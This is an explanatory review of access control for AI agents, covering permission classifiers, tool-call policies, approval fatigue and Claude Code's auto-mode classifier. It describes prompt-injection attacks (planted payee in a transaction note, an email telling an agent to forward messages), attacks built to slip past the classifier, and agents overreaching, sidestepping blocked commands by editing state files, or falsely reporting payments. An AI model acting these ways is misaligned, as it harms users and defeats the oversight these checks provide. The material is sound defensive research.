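Noyan had already released the data for the experiment in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). It contains 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments, each labelled with the minimum permissions the task needs, chosen from a list of 15. A language model wrote the descriptions and the labels in separate passes so that the descriptions would not be written to fit the labels.

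Human review of 60 tasks gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This figure was calculated after disagreements had been settled, so it overstates how closely two people working separately would agree. Noyan also revised the data and the company's policy together until only 3 tasks broke a role limit, down from 46. A real company's role limits would probably fit its work less neatly.

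Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Training took about fourteen minutes on one modest graphics processor. Noyan compared the trained model with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from October 2025, which received the list of permissions and six worked examples. The baseline was a simple statistical method that counts words and word pairs.

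| Measure | Word counts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.886 | 0.881 |
| Tasks with an over-grant | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks with an under-grant | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Weighted excess per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of needed permissions that the classifier granted. Noyan averages both over the 15 permissions, so a rare permission counts as much as a common one. The weighted excess adds up the unneeded permissions granted, counting each as 3 in the riskiest tier, 2 in the middle tier and 1 in the safest.

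The two language models have equal F1 scores but make different errors. Haiku granted too much access on 42% of tasks and too little on 11%, while RoBERTa's errors were split almost evenly between the two. Noyan prefers RoBERTa for a security gate because an attacker can exploit an over-grant but gains nothing from an under-grant. A company whose agents do urgent work might reasonably choose Haiku.

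These figures are for thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. At the recommended thresholds, RoBERTa's precision rises to 0.915 and its weighted excess falls to 0.53, while under-grants stay at 21%. Noyan compared the thresholds on the same 100 tasks used to report the results, so the recommended thresholds may do slightly worse on new tasks. The sample is also small, so the long-run under-grant rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

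### Where the 84.4% comes from

The paper's headline result is that the full system removes 84.4% of the "attack surface". The calculation starts from an agent that holds all 15 permissions. Four are in the riskiest tier, eight in the middle and three in the safest, so their total weight is

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Noyan then measures how much of this weight each mechanism takes away from the average task.

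| Mechanism | Weight removed | Share of 31 | Tasks lacking a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role limit | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limit and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limit, classifier and rules | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the role limit is a fairer starting point. It leaves a weight of 22.35, and adding the classifier removes 17.5 of that, or 78.3%. This still large reduction supports Noyan's main claim that permissions fitted to a task can be far narrower than those fitted to a department.

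The measure has a serious flaw, which Noyan acknowledges: it counts every permission that a mechanism removes, including those the task needed. An issuer that refused everything would score 100%. The score rose from 84.2% to 84.4% only because the role limit removed two permissions that the classifier had granted and the tasks needed, which caused two more tasks to fail.

It is also possible to work out roughly what a perfect classifier would score. The real one left an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which 0.53 was unneeded. At least 21 of the 100 tasks lacked a permission weighing 1 or more, which adds at least 0.21. The tasks therefore needed an average weight of at least

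4.89 − 0.53 + 0.21 = 4.57

A perfect classifier would have removed at most 26.43 permissions per task on average, or 85.3%. The real system came within one percentage point of that but left nearly a quarter of tasks without all the permissions they needed, so the percentage removed mostly reflects how few permissions the average task needs. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for judging such systems, and they recommend measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

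### Tasks that start without what they need

An agent that received 600 tasks a day and lacked a necessary permission for 23% of them would run into this problem about 138 times a day. Each time, it would have to ask for the missing permission, find another way to do the task, or fail.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for deploying the system with the power to block. Under-grants had to affect fewer than 10% of tasks, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both at any setting.

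| Thresholds, riskiest tier first | RoBERTa under-grants | RoBERTa precision | Haiku under-grants | Haiku precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.898 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 18% | 0.885 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 10% | 0.697 |

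Lowering the thresholds doesn't solve the problem. Haiku's loosest setting reduces under-grants by only one point compared with the setting two rows above it, and sharply lowers precision. Noyan also calculated that using a fixed list of approved cases, instead of the classifier, to decide who could send external email would reduce under-grants from 21% to 18% and raise precision to 0.940.

Noyan blames the remaining errors mainly on permissions that are too broad. Permission to read the database accounts for a quarter of all over-grants, or 34% when they are weighted by tier. Because it covers both harmless and confidential tables, Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is. Broad permissions are a convincing explanation for the over-grants but a weaker one for the under-grants, which are spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. Splitting permissions would also give the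 classifier more decisions to get right.

A classifier is less likely to grant every permission a task needs when the task needs several. If it grants each needed permission 92% of the time, and its errors are independent, a task that needs three will get all of them only 78% of the time (0.92³).

An earlier experiment showed the same difficulty. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the authorization server compare each requested scope with the task before issuing a token. Its dataset contains tasks that need one, two or three tools from real MCP servers. According to the project's page, *ASTRA* by Outshift by Cisco, a language model judged individual requests better than a method based on similar wording, but it wrongly refused more requests as tasks needed more tools, especially when they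 needed three.

A company could make the prediction easier by making it less detailed. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) sorts tasks into six types, such as summarisation, and gives each type a fixed set of tools before the session starts. The agent isn't told about the other tools, and the host program blocks them. In a test on 400 harmless tasks, 100 for each version of the system, the version with a trained model cut the average number of available tools from 13 to 4.5. Handwritten rules for each type cut it to 5.8, so the trained model added only a little. The agents made about one tool call per task, so the test provides little evidence about longer work. The main measure was the share of available tools that the agent used, which doesn't show whether a task lacked a tool it needed.

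### A backup layer that never acted

The last two rows of the attack-surface table are identical, which makes the forbidden combinations look useless. There are three rules:

- An agent that can read the database loses web requests, except in Data and Analytics.
- An agent that can read the database loses external email, except in four departments whose work requires both.
- An agent that can read uploaded files loses web requests, in every department.

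Each rule is meant to stop an agent from carrying private data out of the company or from acting on instructions in a file from an outsider. On the 100 test tasks, RoBERTa never granted a pair that the rules forbid, even at its loosest thresholds, so the rules had nothing to remove. With Haiku at its loosest setting, the rules removed permissions on four tasks, and on three of those they removed one that the task needed.

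The exceptions for departments were essential. When Noyan removed the exceptions, the first two rules acted on seven tasks. In six, they took away a permission that the classifier had correctly granted, and the share of tasks lacking a permission they needed rose from 23% to 28%.

Noyan argues that testing a backup while the other layers are working will always undervalue it. It is better to remove the earlier layers one at a time and measure what the backup still prevents. Without the classifier, every agent receives its department's full role limit, and the rules do make a difference.

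| Department | Weight of role limit | After the rules | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Customer Success | 21 | 21 | None |
| Finance | 19 | 19 | None |
| Legal and Compliance | 16 | 16 | None |

The rules cut the first three limits by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which never needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. For example, every department's agents may read uploaded files, so an analyst's agent lost web requests even when its task involved no uploaded file. The rules work much better on a short list of permissions that a classifier has already fitted to the task. Noyan concludes that without such a list, the system should apply the rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission of a pair.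 The experiment didn't include this check during execution.

The reduction of 11.5% to 13.6% may understate the benefit. It is calculated by adding up the weights of individual permissions, but the rules exist because some permissions are far more dangerous together. Blocking web requests for an agent that reads the database lowers the total weight by only 3 points, yet it could close the agent's easiest way to send the data out. A test with real attacks would measure the benefit better than a sum of weights.

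### When the description is hostile or incomplete

All 600 descriptions are of legitimate tasks, so these results don't measure how the system performs under attack. Noyan expects the classifier to grant unneeded permissions if someone poisons the description, for instance by adding a sentence that makes reading the database sound necessary.

The risk depends on who writes the task description. If an employee types it, an outsider has no easy way to change it. But many companies will want agents to start work from a support ticket or a forwarded email, and then an attacker may write the text that sets the agent's permissions. In the shop, the issuer could give the classifier only the type of case from the shop's own records, not the customer's message. If the classifier fails, the role limit and the rules still apply, but in Noyan's engineering department they would leave an agent with permissions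 weighing 23 out of a possible 31.

An honest description can also be too short to show which permissions a task needs. A classifier can't tell from "Fix the failing build" whether the fault is in this repository or one it depends on, and the agent may find out only after an hour of work. This weakens Noyan's argument that a small classifier can keep supervising agents as they become more capable because it judges the user's request and not the agent's reasoning. The argument is sound for short office tasks whose needs are clear from the request. But more capable agents will probably get longer and vaguer assignments, and even a better classifier can't infer what an assignment leaves out.

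### AuthBench and the same errors in larger models

RoBERTa and Haiku are small, and larger models might predict permissions more accurately. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on a harder version of the problem. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for coding agents. The model receives the instruction and the environment, and before any work begins it must write a policy listing which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs check whether the agent can complete the task under the model's policy and whether an attack can succeed under it.

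The models often made both kinds of error in the same policy, leaving out files the task needed and allowing access to files that were sensitive or that the task never used. To compress a folder of logs, for example, an agent needs the logs, the compression program and somewhere to write the result. A policy could omit the place to write the result and still open the user's whole home folder. Making the whole policy stricter or looser would not fix both errors.

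Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. Each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Some wrote broad policies that let the task succeed but exposed too much, and others wrote policies so tight that they broke the task.

Yan and colleagues conclude that a model has difficulty finding everything a task needs and rejecting everything else in a single attempt, so they split the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists all the access it would use. It then reviews each entry, checking whether the task supports it and how sensitive it is. Among models that tended to withhold too much access, this raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested.

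AuthBench treats the smallest sufficient policy as the correct one. Xu notes that, according to the benchmark's paper, a task may have more than one such policy because different agents can solve it in different ways. This is a practical problem for companies as well as a scoring problem. For example, a policy that grants only the permissions one log-compression program needs will block an agent that chooses another program.

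Newer models still make both kinds of error on the related job of writing access-control policies. *RAISE* (2026) tested models' policies with automatic checks for rules that allow too much or too little. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of those for excessive restriction. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%. Two models trained specially for the job failed 25.3% and 23.2% of the excessive-access checks, and 16.0% and 14.8% of the excessive-restriction checks. These results suggest that training on the specific job can matter more than general ability. They are shares of checks, not tasks, so they can't be compared directly with Noyan's figures.

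The main agent could also predict which permissions its sub-agents need when it hands work to them. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. In its case study, the agent has to decide whether satellite images and other records justify changing a boundary. It gives one sub-agent the images, another the survey measurements and a third the legal definition, each with only the tools and folders for its part. The trained model completed the task with this narrower access, whereas the untrained model gave its sub-agents much broader access. This is only one example, and hidden instructions could have manipulated the main agent before it assigns permissions, so the issuer's own limits would still have to apply.

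With error rates like these, a company shouldn't begin by letting a classifier block work. Noyan's design includes an observe-only mode that records which permissions the system would have withheld but lets the task continue. After a few weeks, the company can see which permissions the classifier predicts well on the company's tasks. It could then enforce the predictions for permissions that would do the most harm if granted unnecessarily, and leave harmless ones in the baseline. The agent would also need a quick way to request a permission the classifier had missed.

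## How can each tool call be checked against the task?

Even if a system perfectly predicts which tools a task needs, the agent can still misuse those tools. Suppose a user tells an agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. The balance is $1,200, so the agent should pay Citi $300. If Chase has one OAuth scope for all transfers, the token that allows this payment also lets the agent send $3,000 to a stranger.

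*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from which this example is adapted, argues that finer scopes can't close this gap. A scope for transfers of up to $500 would still allow payments to anyone, and a separate scope for every payee and amount would be unmanageable. The rich authorization requests described earlier can specify the payee and the amount, but only once both are known, and here nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

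### Rules about a tool's arguments

The payee and the amount are *arguments*, the values an agent supplies when it calls a tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a program between the agent and its tools to compare every call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. The program blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so it can continue the task. For the card payment, a rule could allow transfers only to Citi.

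An organisation can write fixed rules that apply to every task. A language model drafts the rest of the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. Once Citi reports the balance, the model could tighten the payment rule to allow exactly $300. But a hidden instruction in a transaction note might cause it to add John as a payee.

Progent distinguishes these two changes with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula always holds. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

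A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that narrows the policy takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Changing the payee from Citi to John would be an expansion, even though each policy has one payee, because the new policy allows a call that the old one blocked.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the tasks completed. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

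Every expansion in these runs was also approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model wrote policies, with no contribution from the solver's comparison. When the policy stayed fixed after the user's request, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review would take little of a user's time.

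### A policy written from trusted information

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system developed at Google in which a model writes the whole policy before the agent starts work. The model receives the request and whatever information the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's email addresses and file names, but never the text of an email or the result of a tool call. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. Each constraint comes with a written reason that a person can review.

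For the card payment, Conseca's policy could specify the payee but probably not the amount, because the model writes the policy before the balance arrives. Unless the developer supplies the balance as trusted information, the policy could allow a $3,000 payment to Citi. Conseca also checks each call separately, so it wouldn't detect the agent paying the same $300 twice.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 invented tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, another 2024 model. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 without a policy and 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion. They also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one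 where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested.

That is a single attack, so it is little evidence of how Conseca would handle others. Writing a policy also delays each task by up to several seconds. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud has since adopted the prototype's design in its platform for company agents, where it checks proposed tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules.

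### Working out the exact payment

Sharma and colleagues propose a stricter system, PAuth, in which the user's request is itself the authorisation. The user signs the text of the task, and each service works out for itself which calls to expect. For the card payment, this takes four steps:

1. Chase's own language model translates the task into a short program. It sees only the task and the definitions of the tools, so hidden instructions elsewhere can't reach it.
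2. Ordinary code removes everything from the program that doesn't affect the transfer. What remains, called a *slice*, specifies a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.
3. Citi reports the balance in a signed *envelope*, which records both the figure and where it came from. The agent passes the envelope to Chase with its payment request.
4. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and compares the result with the amount requested.

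Chase accepts a $300 payment to Citi. If the agent requests $301 to Citi or $300 to John, Chase asks the user about that specific payment. The agent can't fake a larger balance because it can't sign on Citi's behalf. If the balance were $900, Chase would question any payment.

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench, which is unrelated to Yan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. It has 100 tasks and 634 calls that depart from them, for example by changing a payee or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, 71 of the tasks ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to it indirectly, as when a user asks the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels". After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without interruption.

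GPT-4.1 did most of the translation, and three other models also made no errors on the parts of the benchmark they were tested on. Every service involved has to pay $0.002 to $0.038 per task. The researchers wrote the 634 calls themselves, so the test measures how well the checking works, not how often an attacker could mislead an agent. Every task was clear enough to translate correctly once rewritten, but many real requests won't be.

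Adoption may be a greater obstacle than accuracy. Each service needs a language model and has to see the user's full task, so Chase would learn about any other errands in the same request. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a company could run the checks for less sensitive services in a trusted proxy, so those services would need no changes. The proxy would hold the OAuth tokens, so the protection would fail if someone compromised it.

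### Tracing where the payee came from

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system, AgentCap, that also works without changes to the services. The agent requests permission for each call and declares a purpose from a fixed list. If the request satisfies the policy, AgentCap issues a signed token, and a gateway checks the token before passing on the call. In the paper's example policy for a bank, a token for sending money covers one call and lasts 30 seconds. The agent receives it only if:

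- the declared purpose is to pay a bill or send a payment;
- the agent already holds a valid token for reading the balance;
- the agent holds no permission that the policy forbids alongside payments;
- the payee doesn't come solely from untrusted content;
- the agent's trust score is at least 0.8.

The declared purpose offers little protection by itself, because the model chooses it and a hijacked model could claim to be paying a bill. The check on the payee stops the payment to John, whose name appears only in the transaction note. Citi passes because the user named it. However, the example policy doesn't protect the amount, so AgentCap would allow $3,000 to Citi. It would also allow a payment when the balance was $900, because it checks that the agent may read the balance but doesn't check the balance itself.

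The trust score could let an attacker block a legitimate payment even if the attempted theft fails. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. A refused payment to John would lower it to 0.56, and under the example policy the agent could then no longer pay the user's bill to Citi. Each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so it would take 79 normal actions for the score to return to 0.8.

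*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that keep the expected tool and change only its arguments. ToolFence can require a value to match the user's request exactly or to come from a particular source, such as a bill the user named. It also limits how many times the agent can make the call, which would prevent a second $300 payment. If the agent needs a tool that the original plan left out, a separate model reviews the request. The card payment would be hard to check with ToolFence because a value taken from a source must appear in that source, and Citi reported $1,200, not $300.

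The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of user tasks completed during attacks. InjecAgent is another prompt injection benchmark, and AgentLAB tests attacks spread over several harmless-looking steps.

| System and agent's model | Benchmark | Attacks, unprotected | Attacks, protected | Tasks, unprotected | Tasks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o (2024) | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
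| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o (2024) | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 50.3% |

Each AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered GPT-5.4's task completion rate on AgentDojo by 7.2 percentage points. ToolFence lowered Qwen3-max's completion rate by 2 points and made tasks take 1.63 times as long. Li, Cao and Xiao measured a much larger slowdown of 12.95 times for CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data through a special interpreter.

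Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the benchmark's tool and task descriptions, then left them unchanged during the tests. AgentCap might complete fewer tasks at a company whose users make less predictable requests. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent with GPT-4o, it completed 59.6% of tasks during attacks, compared with AgentCap's 74.9%. Progent's policy model often allowed only the values it had predicted, so it blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

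### When the policy is wrong

These systems enforce their policies reliably, so most of the disagreement is about the policies. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. AgentCap's results support this objection. Apart from attacks that only sought a written answer, the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect or a data field that nobody had labelled.

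Software can catch some of these mistakes before deployment. AgentCap includes an analyser that compares a policy's rules with one another. In a customer service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because the policy required another permission for deletion but also forbade combining the two. The analyser doesn't yet detect unprotected arguments, although Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao think it could.

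*ActGov* (2026) uses a model to draft rules from tool specifications, records of harmless tasks and records of attacks that got through. The harmless tasks show which rules are too strict, and the attacks show which rules are missing. The model's proposed changes must pass verification before they take effect. This should improve a policy over time, but the system can learn from an attack only after somebody has observed it.

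Villa and colleagues also warn that hostile content could persuade a model to loosen the rules, and they recommend that a separate, isolated model evaluate each update. They criticize Progent without considering its solver, which prevents the model from loosening a policy unnoticed. That protection disappears if the approver accepts everything, though even then attacks aimed at Progent's policy model raised the attack success rate only slightly. The solver also allows every change that narrows a policy, so hostile text might still get the model to remove permission to pay Citi.

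Conseca keeps hostile text away from the policy model, but Villa and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could look for a series of permitted calls that together do harm. They also see a paradox in using one language model to secure another. That concern is fair for ordinary errors, since either model can misunderstand a task, but less convincing for prompt injection, because an attacker would first have to get instructions into information the developer trusts, such as a file name.

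### When the user changes the instructions

A policy can also become wrong because the user changes their mind. Suppose the user set a $500 limit for the card payment and, after the agent has read the balance, asks it to pay half instead of a quarter. The payment is now $600, which the old approval doesn't cover, but cancelling every approval would force the user to confirm the payee and the bank account again.

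Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, keep a record of what each part of an authorisation depends on. The amount depends on the balance and the fraction, while the payee depends on neither. When something changes, the system updates only

affected items = changed items ∪ everything that depends on them

Here it recalculates the amount and keeps the payee, the account and the balance. Since $600 is over the limit, it asks the user only whether to raise the limit. It would refuse outright if the payment broke a business rule that the user could not waive. Just before execution, it confirms that nothing it relied on has changed. A later section covers this problem.

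The researchers tested the method on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a model plays a customer who wants to change a booking or return an order. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed without making any change that broke a policy or that the user hadn't authorised.

| Domain and model | No added checks | Progent | Authorization Closure Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
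| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6-Terra | 50.0% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Airline, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 50.0% | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Retail, GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Retail, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 78.1% | 54.4% | 82.5% |

Across all 492 runs, the number with an unsafe change fell from 75 without added checks to 45 with Progent and 8 with the graph. Progent is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, so a test of airline and shop rules doesn't suit it well. Two copies of a language model judged whether each change was safe, and a person settled their disagreements.

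Wang and colleagues also built a test in which permissions or facts change just before the agent acts. When the user could answer up to four questions, the graph let the agent finish 91.7% of cases safely. Discarding all earlier authority after each change lowered that rate to 37.5%, because the agent ran out of questions. Reusing old approvals without checking them lowered it to 25%, mostly because the agent took actions that were no longer authorised.

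The method requires a developer to specify what every tool's actions depend on, and if the developer misses a dependency, an outdated approval could remain in force. Specifying dependencies is manageable for an airline with a fixed set of tools, but it would be much harder for a coding agent that can run any command.

### What a check on tool calls misses

None of these checks tests whether what the agent tells the user is true. The agent could pay Citi $300 and report paying the full balance, or pay nothing and say the bill was settled. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on the agent's text from Progent's scope, and some of the attacks that got past AgentCap were of this kind. The user could check the payment against the bank's record, but a false summary of a long contract would be much harder to notice.

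The checks also can't stop an attacker from influencing a choice that the task leaves open. If a user asks for any hotel under $200, a planted review could steer the agent towards the attacker's hotel, and the booking would satisfy every rule. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks like this from AgentDojo before testing Progent, arguing that a person reading the same false information couldn't detect them either.

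A value can come from the right source and still be wrong. If the user tells the agent to pay the account listed on a bill, and the bill is forged, ToolFence would accept the forger's account number because it came from the source the user chose. A bank might catch the fraud by comparing the payee's name with the account holder's name, which the agent and its gateway don't have.

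## How should an agent get more authority during a task, and who should decide?

Some tasks will need more permissions than an agent has, however carefully a designer sets its limits. A person or another model can decide whether to grant the extra permission, or the issuer can apply a fixed rule. Most coding agents began by asking a person.

### What approval rates show about attention

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic links this to *approval fatigue*, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

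The 93% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself. Suppose one requested command in a thousand is dangerous. A user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests, almost the same as a user who approved everything without reading. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

Anthropic later ran such a test, which it describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

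Testers paid less attention as they saw more prompts, but most missed the dangerous command even when they were fresh. Showing fewer prompts would therefore solve only part of the problem. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so a developer with a live database at stake might do better.

Users seem to examine plans more closely than permission prompts. In the same article, Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Many of those rejections were probably about how to do the work rather than about danger, but the high rejection rate suggests that users were reading the plans.

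Some prompts also give the user too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those and an uninformative prompt in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

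Past approvals are a poor guide to what a user wants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software could learn from them, so that an agent stops asking about web searches if its user always approves them. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Software that learned from those clicks could give an agent standing permission for actions the user had approved without paying attention.

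Asking more often can even reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ requests is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25 and a set of 125 actions, sending everything to the reviewer let through 57% of the actions that called for a refusal or approval. Sending only 64% of the actions let through 42%. An attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious request among fifty harmless ones, which worked 40% of the time against a system that escalated most routine actions. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it doesn't tell a company where its own limit lies. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, and Anthropic's testers came nowhere near that.

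### Letting a model approve

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It replaces most prompts with three levels of automatic decision:

1. Tools that can't change anything run at once, as do commands that match the user's own rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
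3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. This covers shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls because they could contain hidden instructions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the action again, reasoning before it answers. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to the user.

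The original version gave these results in Anthropic's own tests.

| Test set | Error measured | After the first pass | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

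The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Without it, the system would block about one harmless action in twelve, and users might well go back to switching the checks off.

The 17% miss rate represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first pass on these actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history. Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for those who reviewed every action carefully.

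The study of paid testers suggests that the second group is small. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that made it the default on every plan.

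Some other evidence in the announcement is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance.

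Attacks designed to get past the classifier succeeded more often. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld.

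### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release on 128 requests for software operations work. Each request had a clear goal but was vague about the target, its extent or the level of risk. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to project files. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. A user can review such an edit later, but by then other software may have acted on it. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it allowed 70.3% of those that overreached and blocked 31.9% of those that were legitimate. Ji and colleagues chose unusually ambiguous requests,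 so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's. The results suggest that auto mode is weakest when an instruction is vague, though Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

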